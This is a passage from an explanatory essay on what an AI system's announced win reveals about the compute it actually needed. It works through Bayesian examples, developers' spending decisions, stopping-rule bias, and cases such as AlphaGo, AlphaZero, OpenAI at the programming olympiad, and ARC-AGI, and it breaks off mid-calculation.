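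The lower bound also depends on the assumption that extra spending never hurts. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that on tasks designed to reveal this problem, some models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, though accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks. If a system can do worse with more spending, a failure on 32 machines doesn't rule out a win on eight. The win on 64 still shows that the system needs at most 64 machines to win.

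### A worked example

The bound $R \le 64$ leaves many possibilities open, and some may be more likely than others. Bayes' theorem lets us calculate how likely each one is. We start with a prior, the probability of each possibility before we see the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if a given possibility is true. We then multiply each possibility's prior by its likelihood and scale the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each possibility after we see the evidence.

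Suppose a reader thinks the required number of machines is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128, so the prior for each is 1/8. The reader also thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the developer climbed, starting with one machine and doubling until the system won, and a 1/2 chance that the developer started with 64.

If a developer announces "won on 64" after working up from smaller numbers, the system needed exactly 64, because otherwise the climb would have ended earlier or gone on to 128. If the developer started with 64, the system may have needed 64 or any smaller number.

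| Machines needed | Prior | Likelihood if the developer climbed | Likelihood if the developer started at 64 | Average likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 (each) | 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 64 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 128 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For 64 machines, the prior times the average likelihood is 1/8. For each of the six smaller numbers it is 1/16, which makes 3/8 in all. The total is 1/2, so the posterior probability that the system needed 64 machines is

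$$\frac{1/8}{1/2} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

There is a 3/4 chance that the system could have won on fewer machines, and a 1/2 chance that it could have won on eight or fewer.

The announcement is also evidence about where the developer started. Only one in eight climbers would have announced a win on 64, compared with seven in eight of those who started there. The reader should now think there is a 7/8 chance that the developer started at 64.

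The result depends heavily on what the reader believes about the developer's method. If the probability of climbing is $c$, the posterior probability that the system needed 64 machines is $1/(7-6c)$. That is 14% if the developer certainly started at 64, 25% in the example, 63% if climbing is 90% likely, and 100% if it is certain. If the reader also knew that the system had failed on 32 machines, 64 would be the only remaining answer among the possibilities listed, whatever the reader believed about the method.

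The probability also depends on the reader's prior. A reader who has seen similar systems need large amounts of hardware might initially think that 64 is four times as likely as any one of the smaller numbers. After the same announcement, that reader would put the probability that the system needed 64 at 57%.

### Why a developer might choose 64 machines

In the example, the reader simply assumed that some developers start at 64. A model of the developer's decision can explain why they would. Let $V$ be what a win is worth to the developer, $P(x)$ the probability of winning that the developer assigns to spending $x$, and $\text{cost}(x)$ the bill. The developer chooses $x$ to maximise

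$$V \cdot P(x) - \text{cost}(x).$$

This is a special case of the utility function that METR uses to compare agents, with the probability of a win as the score. A developer usually has to guess this probability but can sometimes measure it. METR notes, for example, that OpenAI published the probability that its model would solve the Erdős unit-distance problem, a question in geometry, at different levels of inference compute.

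A developer who knew exactly how much hardware a win required would buy that much, or nothing if the win wasn't worth the price. A developer who is uncertain may buy more than a win requires. Suppose the developer has one chance, such as a live match lasting an hour, and believes, like the reader, that the eight possible levels are equally likely. Each machine costs $5 an hour. Going from 32 machines to 64 costs another $160 and raises the chance of winning by 1/8, which is worthwhile if a win is worth more than $1,280. Going from 64 to 128 costs another $320 for the same gain, which is worthwhile only if a win is worth more than $2,560. A developer who values the win at $2,000 will therefore choose 64, even though six out of seven wins on 64 machines would have been possible with fewer.

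Luck gives developers another reason to buy a lot of hardware. Suppose that each machine makes one independent attempt with probability $p$ of success, that all the attempts run at once, and that each costs $c$. An extra attempt matters only if all the others fail, so the $k$th attempt is worth buying as long as

$$V p(1-p)^{k-1} \ge c.$$

With this rule, quite different circumstances lead to the same purchase:

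| Circumstances | Chance per attempt | Value of a win | Cost per attempt | Attempts to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | $20,000 | $100 | 29 |
| Weaker system | 2.5% | $20,000 | $100 | 64 |
| Larger prize | 10% | $800,000 | $100 | 64 |
| Cheaper hardware | 10% | $20,000 | $2.50 | 64 |
| Very weak system | 0.4% | $20,000 | $100 | 0 |

A reader who sees 64 attempts can't tell whether the system is a quarter as good as in the starting case, the prize is 40 times as large, or the hardware costs a fortieth as much. Spending also doesn't keep rising as the system gets worse. The developer buys more attempts up to a point and then none, because even the first would cost more than it is worth.

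Deadlines also raise costs. A developer with plenty of time can make one attempt after another and stop at the first success. In the starting case, that costs $1,000 on average by the formula in *Cost-of-Pass* by Erol, El and colleagues (2025), compared with $2,900 for 29 attempts at once. A developer on a deadline might also run 64 machines for an hour instead of one for 64 hours, for the same total work.

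A cautious developer will spend even more. In the starting case, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of a win, and 64 would give 99.9%. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. That is plausible for a public demonstration, where failure would be embarrassing.

Ordinary data centres provide some evidence of such caution. *Autopilot* (Findeisen, Świderski and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's engineers had to set limits on the processors and memory that each job could use. A job that went over its limit might slow down or crash, so people asked for more than they needed. The gap between the limit and actual use was 46% in jobs that people managed by hand and 23% when software set the limits. These were general computing jobs, not attempts to beat a target, but a developer reserving machines for an important run has a similar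 reason to ask for too many.

Many tasks have no single winning answer, only better and worse ones, and there the developer has to decide when an answer is good enough. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a version of Pandora's Box, a classic problem in which a person pays to open boxes with random rewards and keeps the best one. With identical boxes whose rewards follow a known distribution, the best policy is to stop at the first reward $v$ that reaches a threshold $\tau$, where

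$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, v-\tau)] = c.$$

A developer should stop generating answers at the first one whose reward reaches a threshold, set where the expected improvement from one more answer equals its cost. Cheaper answers raise the threshold and lengthen the search. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $100, a developer who pays $10 per answer should stop at the first one worth at least about $230, which takes ten answers on average. With the same model at $1 per answer, the threshold is about $461 and the search takes 100 answers on average.

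Kalayci and colleagues also tested a version that learns the distribution as it goes. It matched the quality of generating a fixed number of answers per question, but with 15–35% fewer answers. So with the same model and the same results, a developer who fixes the number in advance will report higher spending than one who adapts it.

It is hard to infer what the developer believed about the system from the spending, because doubling $V$ and halving $P(x)$ at every level of spending leaves $V \cdot P(x)$ unchanged, so the developer makes the same choice. For example, one developer may be sure that a problem has a solution and value a solution at $20,000, while another thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists but values it at $40,000. If they otherwise agree about the system, they will buy the same hardware.

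*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities (2022)* describes the general form of this problem. When the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world, observed choices alone can't identify a person's beliefs. Outside information about the stakes helps. A student who spends $320 of their own money on a puzzle probably thought a smaller sum was likely to fail. A company with idle machines and a product launch the next morning might spend $320 even if it expected a smaller sum to work, so its spending is much weaker evidence of what it believed.

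### From "they spent it" to "they needed it"

People often reason that a developer wouldn't have used 64 machines unless the system needed them. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. All 64 machines contributed to the win.
2. The developer knew how few machines would be enough.
3. The developer wanted to use as few as possible and was able to do so.
4. No other way of running the same model would have won with fewer.

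If all four are true, the system did need 64 machines. Each of them can fail.

Even when a system wins, much of its computing may have contributed nothing. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that five reasoning models produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of six open models at successive points and had each model answer 16 times from every point. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first reached its highest measured level. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy was 9 percentage points below that level.

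The 9-point drop is probably somewhat too large, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. The waste is also harder to avoid than to see afterwards, since Guan and colleagues found the best stopping point by using the right answers, which a developer working on a new problem doesn't have. Min and colleagues built a method for deciding when to stop without knowing the answer, and it saved 26.2% of tokens with no loss of accuracy, so at least a quarter of the tokens were avoidable in practice. Both studies used fairly small models, and the largest systems of late 2026 may waste more or less.

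A developer attempting something new usually doesn't know how few machines would be enough. Nobody has seen the system beat the champions before, so the developer can only guess from easier targets or find out by trying. The guess may be far too high or far too low, but one that is too low leads to a failure, which may never be announced.

Developers also have many reasons to use more machines than they need, including the prizes, deadlines and caution described above. Some can't choose the number freely. For example, if a cloud provider rents machines only in blocks of 64, a developer has to rent 64 for a job that needs five.

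The premise that no other way of running the model would have won with fewer machines is a strong assumption. Economists call a producer technically efficient if it can't reduce any input without producing less. Erol and colleagues apply this idea to language models, and their results show how inefficient a careless choice can be. A correct sum of two two-digit numbers cost about 1.9 cents with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and about 0.005 cents with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Using o1 therefore meant paying roughly 400 times more than necessary. That comparison is between models, but the amount of computing a single model needs can also depend on the scaffold and on whether the model does one long run or many short ones.

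A better argument that the developer needed the hardware is that a win on eight machines would be more impressive to announce than a win on 64, so a developer who could have reported eight would presumably have done so. This works only if the developer went back and tested the system on fewer machines, and there may be little reason to pay for more runs after a win.

In the worked example, suppose that half of the developers who start at 64 would, after winning, find the smallest number that works and report that instead. The announcement "won on 64" would then be less likely when a smaller number would have been enough, so the posterior probability that the system needed 64 rises from 25% to 40%. This argument therefore has some force, but fewer machines would still probably have been enough.

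### When the win depends on luck

Required spending is a fixed number only if the system always wins above it, and real systems are less consistent than that. Guan and colleagues had each model reason through the same question 16 times, and the share of tokens that came after the accuracy peak differed by 20 percentage points between two typical runs. When luck affects the result, required spending has to be defined with a probability, such as the least spending that gives a 90% chance of a win.

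Luck also weakens the evidence from a failure. Suppose that the developer climbs from one machine to 64, and that each machine makes one independent attempt. The first six runs use 63 machines and all fail. The seventh run, with 64 machines, wins. The chance of this record is

$$(1-p)^{63}\left[1-(1-p)^{64}\right],$$

which is highest when $p$ is about 1.1%. At that rate, a second run on 64 machines would win only about half the time, while a second run on 32 would win about 30% of the time. So the failure on 32 and the win on 64 don't place a threshold between the two. A reader who expects the system to win on 64 machines from now on is likely to be disappointed.

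The same thing happens with attempts made one after another. If a developer keeps trying until the first success, on try $N$, the natural estimate of the success rate is $1/N$. A system that first succeeds on its fourth try seems to succeed a quarter of the time. But this estimate is biased upwards, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure is higher than the true rate:

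$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

If $p = 10\%$, the average estimate is about 26%. One developer in ten succeeds on the first try and estimates the rate at 100%. Those developers alone contribute 10 percentage points to the average, as much as the true rate, and everyone else's estimates raise it further.

The exaggeration grows as the problem gets harder. If the true rate is 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, almost five times as high. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average estimate is about seven times as high. Developers are most likely to keep trying on problems their systems rarely solve, so the bias is largest where announcements attract the most attention.

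The estimate is too high on average, but not every time. With a true rate of 10%, the estimate is too high 61% of the time, exactly right 4% of the time and too low 35% of the time. A single success also leaves the true rate very uncertain. If the first success comes on the tenth try, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.25% to 34%.

It might seem that some correction to $1/N$ would remove the bias. There is only one, and it is useless. Let $T(n)$ be the estimate that a corrected method gives when the first success comes on try $n$. For the method to be unbiased, its average must equal $p$ whatever $p$ is:

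$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T(n)\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = p.$$

Dividing both sides by $p$ gives

$$T(1) + T(2)(1-p) + T(3)(1-p)^2 + \cdots = 1.$$

The left side can equal 1 for every value of $p$ only if $T(1) = 1$ and all the other terms are zero. The method must therefore estimate the success rate at 100% after a success on the first try and at 0% after a success on any later try, even though a 0% rate would make that success impossible. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* derives this estimator as a special case of a more general theorem.

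In *Estimate Probability Parameter of a Geometric Distribution*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, Millard notes that the usual unbiased formula requires at least two successes, so it isn't defined for a single first success. Even with two or more successes, the uncorrected estimate, the number of successes divided by the number of tries, is biased. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) warns that the bias may be considerable when the experimenter waits for only a few successes.

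The same record does give an unbiased estimate of the average cost of a success, because the average of $N$ is exactly $1/p$. If each try costs $100 and the first success comes on the tenth, the estimate is the $1,000 the developer has spent. This estimate is very noisy. When a success takes ten tries on average, the standard deviation of $N$ is about 9.5. The estimate also becomes biased if readers hear only from developers who got lucky. Statisticians disagree about how much the stopping rule should matter to a reader who has the full record of tries, but an announcement that leaves out the failures doesn't provide that record.

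### What the win does establish

Even after these deductions, the announcement shows that the whole system (the model, scaffold, verifier, hardware and any human help) can reach the target in an hour-long run on 64 machines, which costs $320 at $5 a machine. Whether that evidence is enough depends on what the reader has to decide.

Suppose a developer plans a single run on 64 machines and wins. A company that owns eight machines learns little from this, because the win doesn't show whether eight would be enough. The win rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence, so a company that wants to repeat the feat every week still doesn't know how often the system succeeds.

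For other decisions, an upper bound on the cost is enough. Suppose an official wants to know whether a group with $1,000 could afford a system that can do a harmful task, such as breaking into a protected network. A genuine win at that task for $320 shows that the group could, provided it can get the same model and set it up the same way. The official's answer would be the same if the system could also have won on $40 worth of machines.

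Reliability can be irrelevant too. A mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true needs only one correct proof. Once a proof checker has accepted the proof, the mathematician can rely on the theorem, even if the system would fail on the next thousand attempts and the developer used far more hardware than necessary.

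## Wins whose hardware was later checked: Go, chess, programming and ARC-AGI

IBM retired the chess computer Deep Blue after it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so nobody found out whether a smaller machine would have won. For several later wins, the developer or someone else published results for at least one other level of hardware spending, so a reader can compare the hardware the developer announced with the hardware the win required.

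### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. It ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that evaluated its neural networks. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, announced the win and also measured how strong the program was with more and fewer chips. They had different versions play at two seconds a move and calculated Elo ratings, which turn a rating gap $d$ into an expected score:

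$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

Fan's rating on the same scale was 2,908. The last two columns below give AlphaGo's chances, estimated with the formula, of beating Fan in one game and of winning at least three of five.

| GPUs | AlphaGo's rating | Chance of winning a game | Chance of winning three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,738 | 27% | 13% |
| 8 | 2,890 | 47% | 45% |
| 64 | 2,937 | 54% | 58% |
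| 112 | 3,079 | 73% | 87% |
| 176 | 3,140 | 79% | 94% |
| 280 | 3,168 | 82% | 95% |

Going from 176 GPUs to 280 added only 28 rating points, which would have raised AlphaGo's chance of winning the match from 93.6% to 95.4%. The gain was small partly because the hardware grew by only 59%, but the gain per doubling was also lower, at about 42 points compared with an average of 56 between 8 GPUs and 176.

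How well the figure of 176 GPUs reflects what AlphaGo needed depends on how sure of winning DeepMind wanted to be. AlphaGo needed between 112 and 176 GPUs for a 90% chance of winning, so the announced hardware was about right for that goal. An even chance required only 8 to 64 GPUs, making the announced hardware about 3 to 22 times what was needed. These estimates are rough because the match games were slower than the test games. Still, AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan, counting five informal ones, which is close to the 79% in the table.

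In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Accounts of its hardware differ. *The Economist* reported 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, which are the numbers for the largest version in the 2016 paper. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said during the match that AlphaGo was using roughly the same computing power as against Fan, because spreading the search over more machines brought diminishing returns. Two months later, Google disclosed that AlphaGo had run on tensor processing units (TPUs), its own chips for neural networks. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of TPUs as 48.

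The last two accounts are compatible, since 48 of the new chips could have done about as much work as 176 GPUs. The figure of 280 GPUs probably came from the earlier paper. Press coverage therefore gave the wrong kind of chip as well as the wrong number.

DeepMind improved AlphaGo's networks between the two matches, and more hardware can't explain most of the program's gain in strength. The 2017 paper rates the version that beat Fan at 3,144 and the version that beat Lee at 3,739. At 56 points per doubling of hardware, gaining those 595 points from hardware alone would have taken more than ten doublings, or over 1,000 times as much hardware.

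The next versions needed far fewer chips. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, ran on a single machine with four TPUs and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Without searching ahead, its network still rated 3,055, only 89 points below the version that had searched with 176 GPUs. Longer and better training had replaced most of what search contributed in 2015.

AlphaGo Zero's strength on four TPUs doesn't show that the 2016 version could have beaten Lee with four. AlphaGo Zero had a different network, and DeepMind didn't publish the older version's rating on fewer TPUs.

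### AlphaZero and Stockfish

DeepMind did run such a test for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero used four TPUs, while Stockfish ran 64 threads on ordinary processors. Both had one minute per move.

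Chess players objected that the hardware was unequal and the conditions unfair. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, told Chess.com that Stockfish had far too little memory for that many threads. He also complained that the version was a year old and that a fixed minute per move made its time management useless, because Stockfish normally spends longer on critical positions.

The complaint about hardware is hard to settle by counting operations. TPUs perform many more operations per second than ordinary processors, but they are the operations that neural networks need. Stockfish 8 had no neural network, so four TPUs wouldn't have helped it. AlphaZero also examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, so by that measure it had less computing power.

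DeepMind responded with a much larger match of 1,000 games, reported in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 times as much memory as before. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% in the first match to 57% in the second. By the Elo formula, its lead shrank from about 100 points to 52. The critics were probably right that the first match exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage, but any who expected fair conditions to reverse the result were wrong.

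The 2018 paper also reports games in which AlphaZero had less time than Stockfish. It still came out ahead with a tenth of the time, but lost with a thirtieth. With the same program and chips, outscoring Stockfish therefore required between a thirtieth and a tenth of the spending AlphaZero used at full time. These games also weaken the objection about hardware. Even if four TPUs gave AlphaZero a fivefold advantage over Stockfish's processors, it would still have won with that advantage removed.

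### OpenAI at the programming olympiad

In the next case, the hardware may not have changed between the failure and the win. The International Olympiad in Informatics is a programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks, and an official grader runs every submitted program and awards points for the subtasks the program solves. A contestant can submit at most 50 programs per problem, and only the best result on each subtask counts.

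In 2024, OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model with extra training on code, in the International Olympiad in Informatics. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's report on the system, describes how the system chose its submissions. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs, along with 256 random test inputs for each subtask. Software then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all the inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups.

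With 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it at the 49th percentile of contestants. Choosing those submissions at random from the same candidate solutions would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal cutoff of about 360.

The main change between the two scores was in access to the official grader, which grew by a factor of 200, so the scores don't show that the system does better with more computing. o1-ioi had already generated 10,000 candidate programs for the contest itself. (OpenAI's report gives that number per problem in one place and per subtask in another, so the total is unclear.) These included enough correct programs for a gold medal, but the system failed to identify them.

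A company could use o1-ioi in the way that produced 362 points if it had a complete set of tests for the software it wants, but without those tests its performance would be closer to the 213-point result.

OpenAI then ran a later model, o3, on the same six problems with the normal limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64. The method was much simpler. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,024 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most inference compute. The better model therefore reached a gold-level score without the relaxed limit. It's less clear whether o3 also used less compute in total, because it wrote fewer programs but may have reasoned for longer about each, and the report doesn't give token counts.

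By 2025, several systems had reached gold-medal scores under the normal submission limit. OpenAI announced in August that its general-purpose reasoning models had scored high enough to place sixth among the human contestants at that year's olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that the rules still allowed 50 submissions per problem and that roughly the top twelfth of contestants received gold.

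*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) soon reported a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The method was a more elaborate version of the 2024 approach. It generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from them in turn. The comparison with o1-ioi is loose because the problems were different, but it suggests that better candidates and better selection can replace thousands of extra submissions.

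*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on an open model from Nvidia, reports the model's score at two points as the number of generations grew. The model worked in rounds, writing 40 programs per round and using the grader's verdicts on earlier submissions. It scored 439.28, enough for a gold medal, within 2,000 generations, and 507.66 within 5,000. If Nvidia had published only the higher score, a reader who assumed that gold required 5,000 generations would have overestimated the number needed by a factor of at least 2.5.

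### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The benchmark's grand prize required a score of 85%. In December 2024, ARC Prize published two results for a preview of o3. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%, at a cost then estimated at $20 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% and used 172 times as much computing.

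So the spending required for 85% was somewhere between those two levels. If the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of spending, reaching 85% took about 58 times the smaller amount, or about a third of the larger. The straight line is only a guess, since two points aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve.

The dollar cost of the larger run is uncertain too. Early readers of ARC Prize's chart put it at about $3,000 per puzzle. In April 2025, ARC Prize suggested it could have been as much as $30,000, based on the price of another OpenAI model, and in December 2025 it used an estimate of $4,500. The estimates differed by up to a factor of ten, even though people knew the number of samples.

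Most of the excitement came from a comparison with o1, which had scored at most 32% a few months earlier. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord objected to this comparison because o1 and o3 had never run at the same cost per puzzle. The cheaper o3 configuration used more than ten times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1 configuration, and the more expensive one used more than 1,000 times as much. The chart's logarithmic horizontal axis made these gaps look small.

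Ord also notes that on such charts, where the cost axis is logarithmic, a straight line means each equal gain multiplies the cost by the same factor. Plain repeated sampling produced such lines in *Large Language Monkeys*, so a straight line alone doesn't show that a new model is doing anything cleverer than that.

Ord would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau. Alpha-beta pruning, a classic improvement to game-playing programs, can make the line steeper. It lets a program skip moves that can't affect its decision. At best, this halves the exponent in the computation needed to look further ahead, which doubles the slope on a chart like Ord's. Moving the whole curve to the left, by contrast, lowers the cost of every score by a constant factor. Ord thought o3 was probably better than o1 at equal cost, but that the published data were weak evidence of this, partly because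 OpenAI had also tuned o3 on the benchmark's training puzzles.

That argument holds up well, but Ord's forecast doesn't. Ord noted that an untrained person could solve a puzzle for about $3, so the larger o3 run cost about 1,000 times as much as a human. Algorithms were improving about threefold a year and chips were getting 1.4 times cheaper, so costs should fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost of matching o3's score would fall to the human price in about five years. Ord called the estimate rough and guessed that the fall would take less than six years.

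In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 1/390 of its estimate for o3. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for about 52 cents per puzzle. Anyone who used o3's cost to predict when such scores would become affordable would have been wrong by years.

### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has a second result that varies the scaffold instead of the hardware. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it did so only with a special setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard scaffold, according to the ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

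In July, OpenAI had shown how much the setup matters by turning on preserved reasoning and condensed histories for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of one game with these settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. OpenAI says the settings also made the model more efficient. A developer could have kept adding hardware to the standard setup without learning that the model was not retaining its earlier reasoning.

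The headline result, from the adapted setup, is less useful for comparing the two models than the standard scaffold result, because scores on the adapted setup have reached the top of the scale. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% on it in September, so the newer model gained 0.1 points. On the standard scaffold, the newer model gained 7.6 points, from 62.7% to 70.3%.

A system built for the benchmark may need much less hardware than a leading general model. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using open-source software that runs offline. That score isn't fairly comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, since the competitors could design everything around this kind of game. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now plots scores against cost per task, so readers can at least check whether two systems overlap in cost before comparing them.

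### Why later wins cost less

A later win at lower cost can mean that the first winner spent more than it needed to or that the later system was better. Let $X_1$ be the first winner's spending and $R_1$ the spending its system required, and let $X_2$ and $R_2$ be the same quantities for the later winner. Then

$$\frac{X_1}{X_2} = \frac{X_1}{R_1} \times \frac{R_1}{R_2} \times \frac{R_2}{X_2}.$$

The first factor on the right is the first winner's overspending. The second is the improvement from one system to the next, including cheaper chips if spending is measured in dollars. The third accounts for the later winner's overspending and is at most 1.

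For AlphaZero, the overspending was by a factor of 10 to 30, and the system itself did not improve. For AlphaGo, the number of TPUs fell from 48 to 4, a factor of 12, but we can't tell how much of that was overspending and how much was improvement without knowing how the 2016 version would have played on fewer chips. The improvement was probably large, because AlphaGo Zero with four TPUs was far stronger than it needed to be to beat Lee.

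The cost per puzzle fell by a factor of about 390 from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and the two o3 results allow a rough estimate of how much of that drop was improvement. If o3 needed a third of its larger budget to reach 85%, it overspent by a factor of three, and the improvement was at least 130-fold. In the most extreme case, o3 could have reached 85% with barely more than its smaller budget. It would then have overspent by a factor of 172, and the improvement would be only a little over twofold. That is unlikely, but two results can't rule it out.

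Large improvements are common enough that improvement should be a reader's first guess when a later win is much cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. The report's summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents.

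The price falls fastest just after a score first becomes possible, by 75-fold per year, and slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. Overspending would produce the same pattern, and the data don't distinguish between the two explanations. The first system to reach a score has often used a lot of computing, and people find out only later how much of it was unnecessary.

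The 13-fold figure warrants caution. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI warned that rapid cost reductions may partly be an artefact of benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them and may be more brittle on other tasks. The rate also varies widely with the level of performance chosen. An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year.

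The August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence*, by Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, seemed to contradict this. It reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling. The November version withdraws that result because the data can't establish it. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used per task, from summer 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. All the estimated trends in price per task are compatible with either a rise or a fall. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

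Zhu combined about 21,000 list prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores. Zhu found that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% per year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of that decline came in 2025.

Both this and the 13-fold figure can be true, because a task's cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs $1. A year later, another model costs $6 per million tokens and uses only 13,000 tokens on the same task. The price per token has fallen by 40%, but the cost of the task has fallen almost 13-fold, to about 8 cents.

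The two studies also follow different models. Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach each score, including the choice of reasoning effort, while Zhu's index averages over all models on sale. When Zhu instead followed the cheapest model above a fairly high level of capability, the price per token fell by about 57% per year, or 2.3-fold. This is faster than the average but still leaves a gap between the studies. Fewer tokens per task may explain much of that gap, and the different periods and benchmarks may explain some of it.

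A developer who wants the top score this month may have to pay more than last year's winner did, even as last year's score becomes almost free to match.

In the opening case, the developer spent $320 to beat the champions on 64 machines. A year later, at Epoch AI's average rate, another developer might match that score for about $25. That would fit the general trend and wouldn't show that the first developer had wasted $295. Someone would have to rerun the original system on fewer machines to find out whether the first developer had overspent.

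## Whether the rule for stopping matters

A win often ends the testing, as it did for Deep Blue. The machine lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. IBM upgraded it, and in May 1997 it won a second six-game match 3½–2½. Kasparov then asked for ten more games, but Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch* reports that the machine's designers wouldn't promise another match. In September, IBM announced that it was ending the project. "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on," an IBM spokesperson said, according to Keene's *Blue funk* (1997).

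The 1997 match is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player. *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue* shows that it won two games, lost one and drew three. Suppose that two players draw 40% of their games and are equally likely to win each of the rest. Each player would win a six-game match about 40% of the time. A player who can ask for a second match has a 64% chance of winning at least one, and a player who can ask for a third has a 78% chance.

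Perhaps IBM would have kept building and playing until it won. If so, should a reader give the 1997 games less weight? Deciding whether to collect more data by looking at the results so far is called optional stopping, and statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether it should change how much weight the results get.

### Nine successes and three failures

Suppose a developer tests a system on puzzles of the same kind, and it solves nine and fails three. A sceptic believes the system solves only half of such puzzles. One way to measure the evidence against this belief is a p-value, the probability, if the sceptic is right, of a result at least this favourable to the system. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

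To calculate the p-value, we have to list the results that would have been at least as favourable, and that list depends on when the developer planned to stop. If the developer planned to use 12 puzzles, the list contains 9, 10, 11 and 12 successes:

$$\frac{220+66+12+1}{2^{12}} = \frac{299}{4096} \approx 0.073.$$

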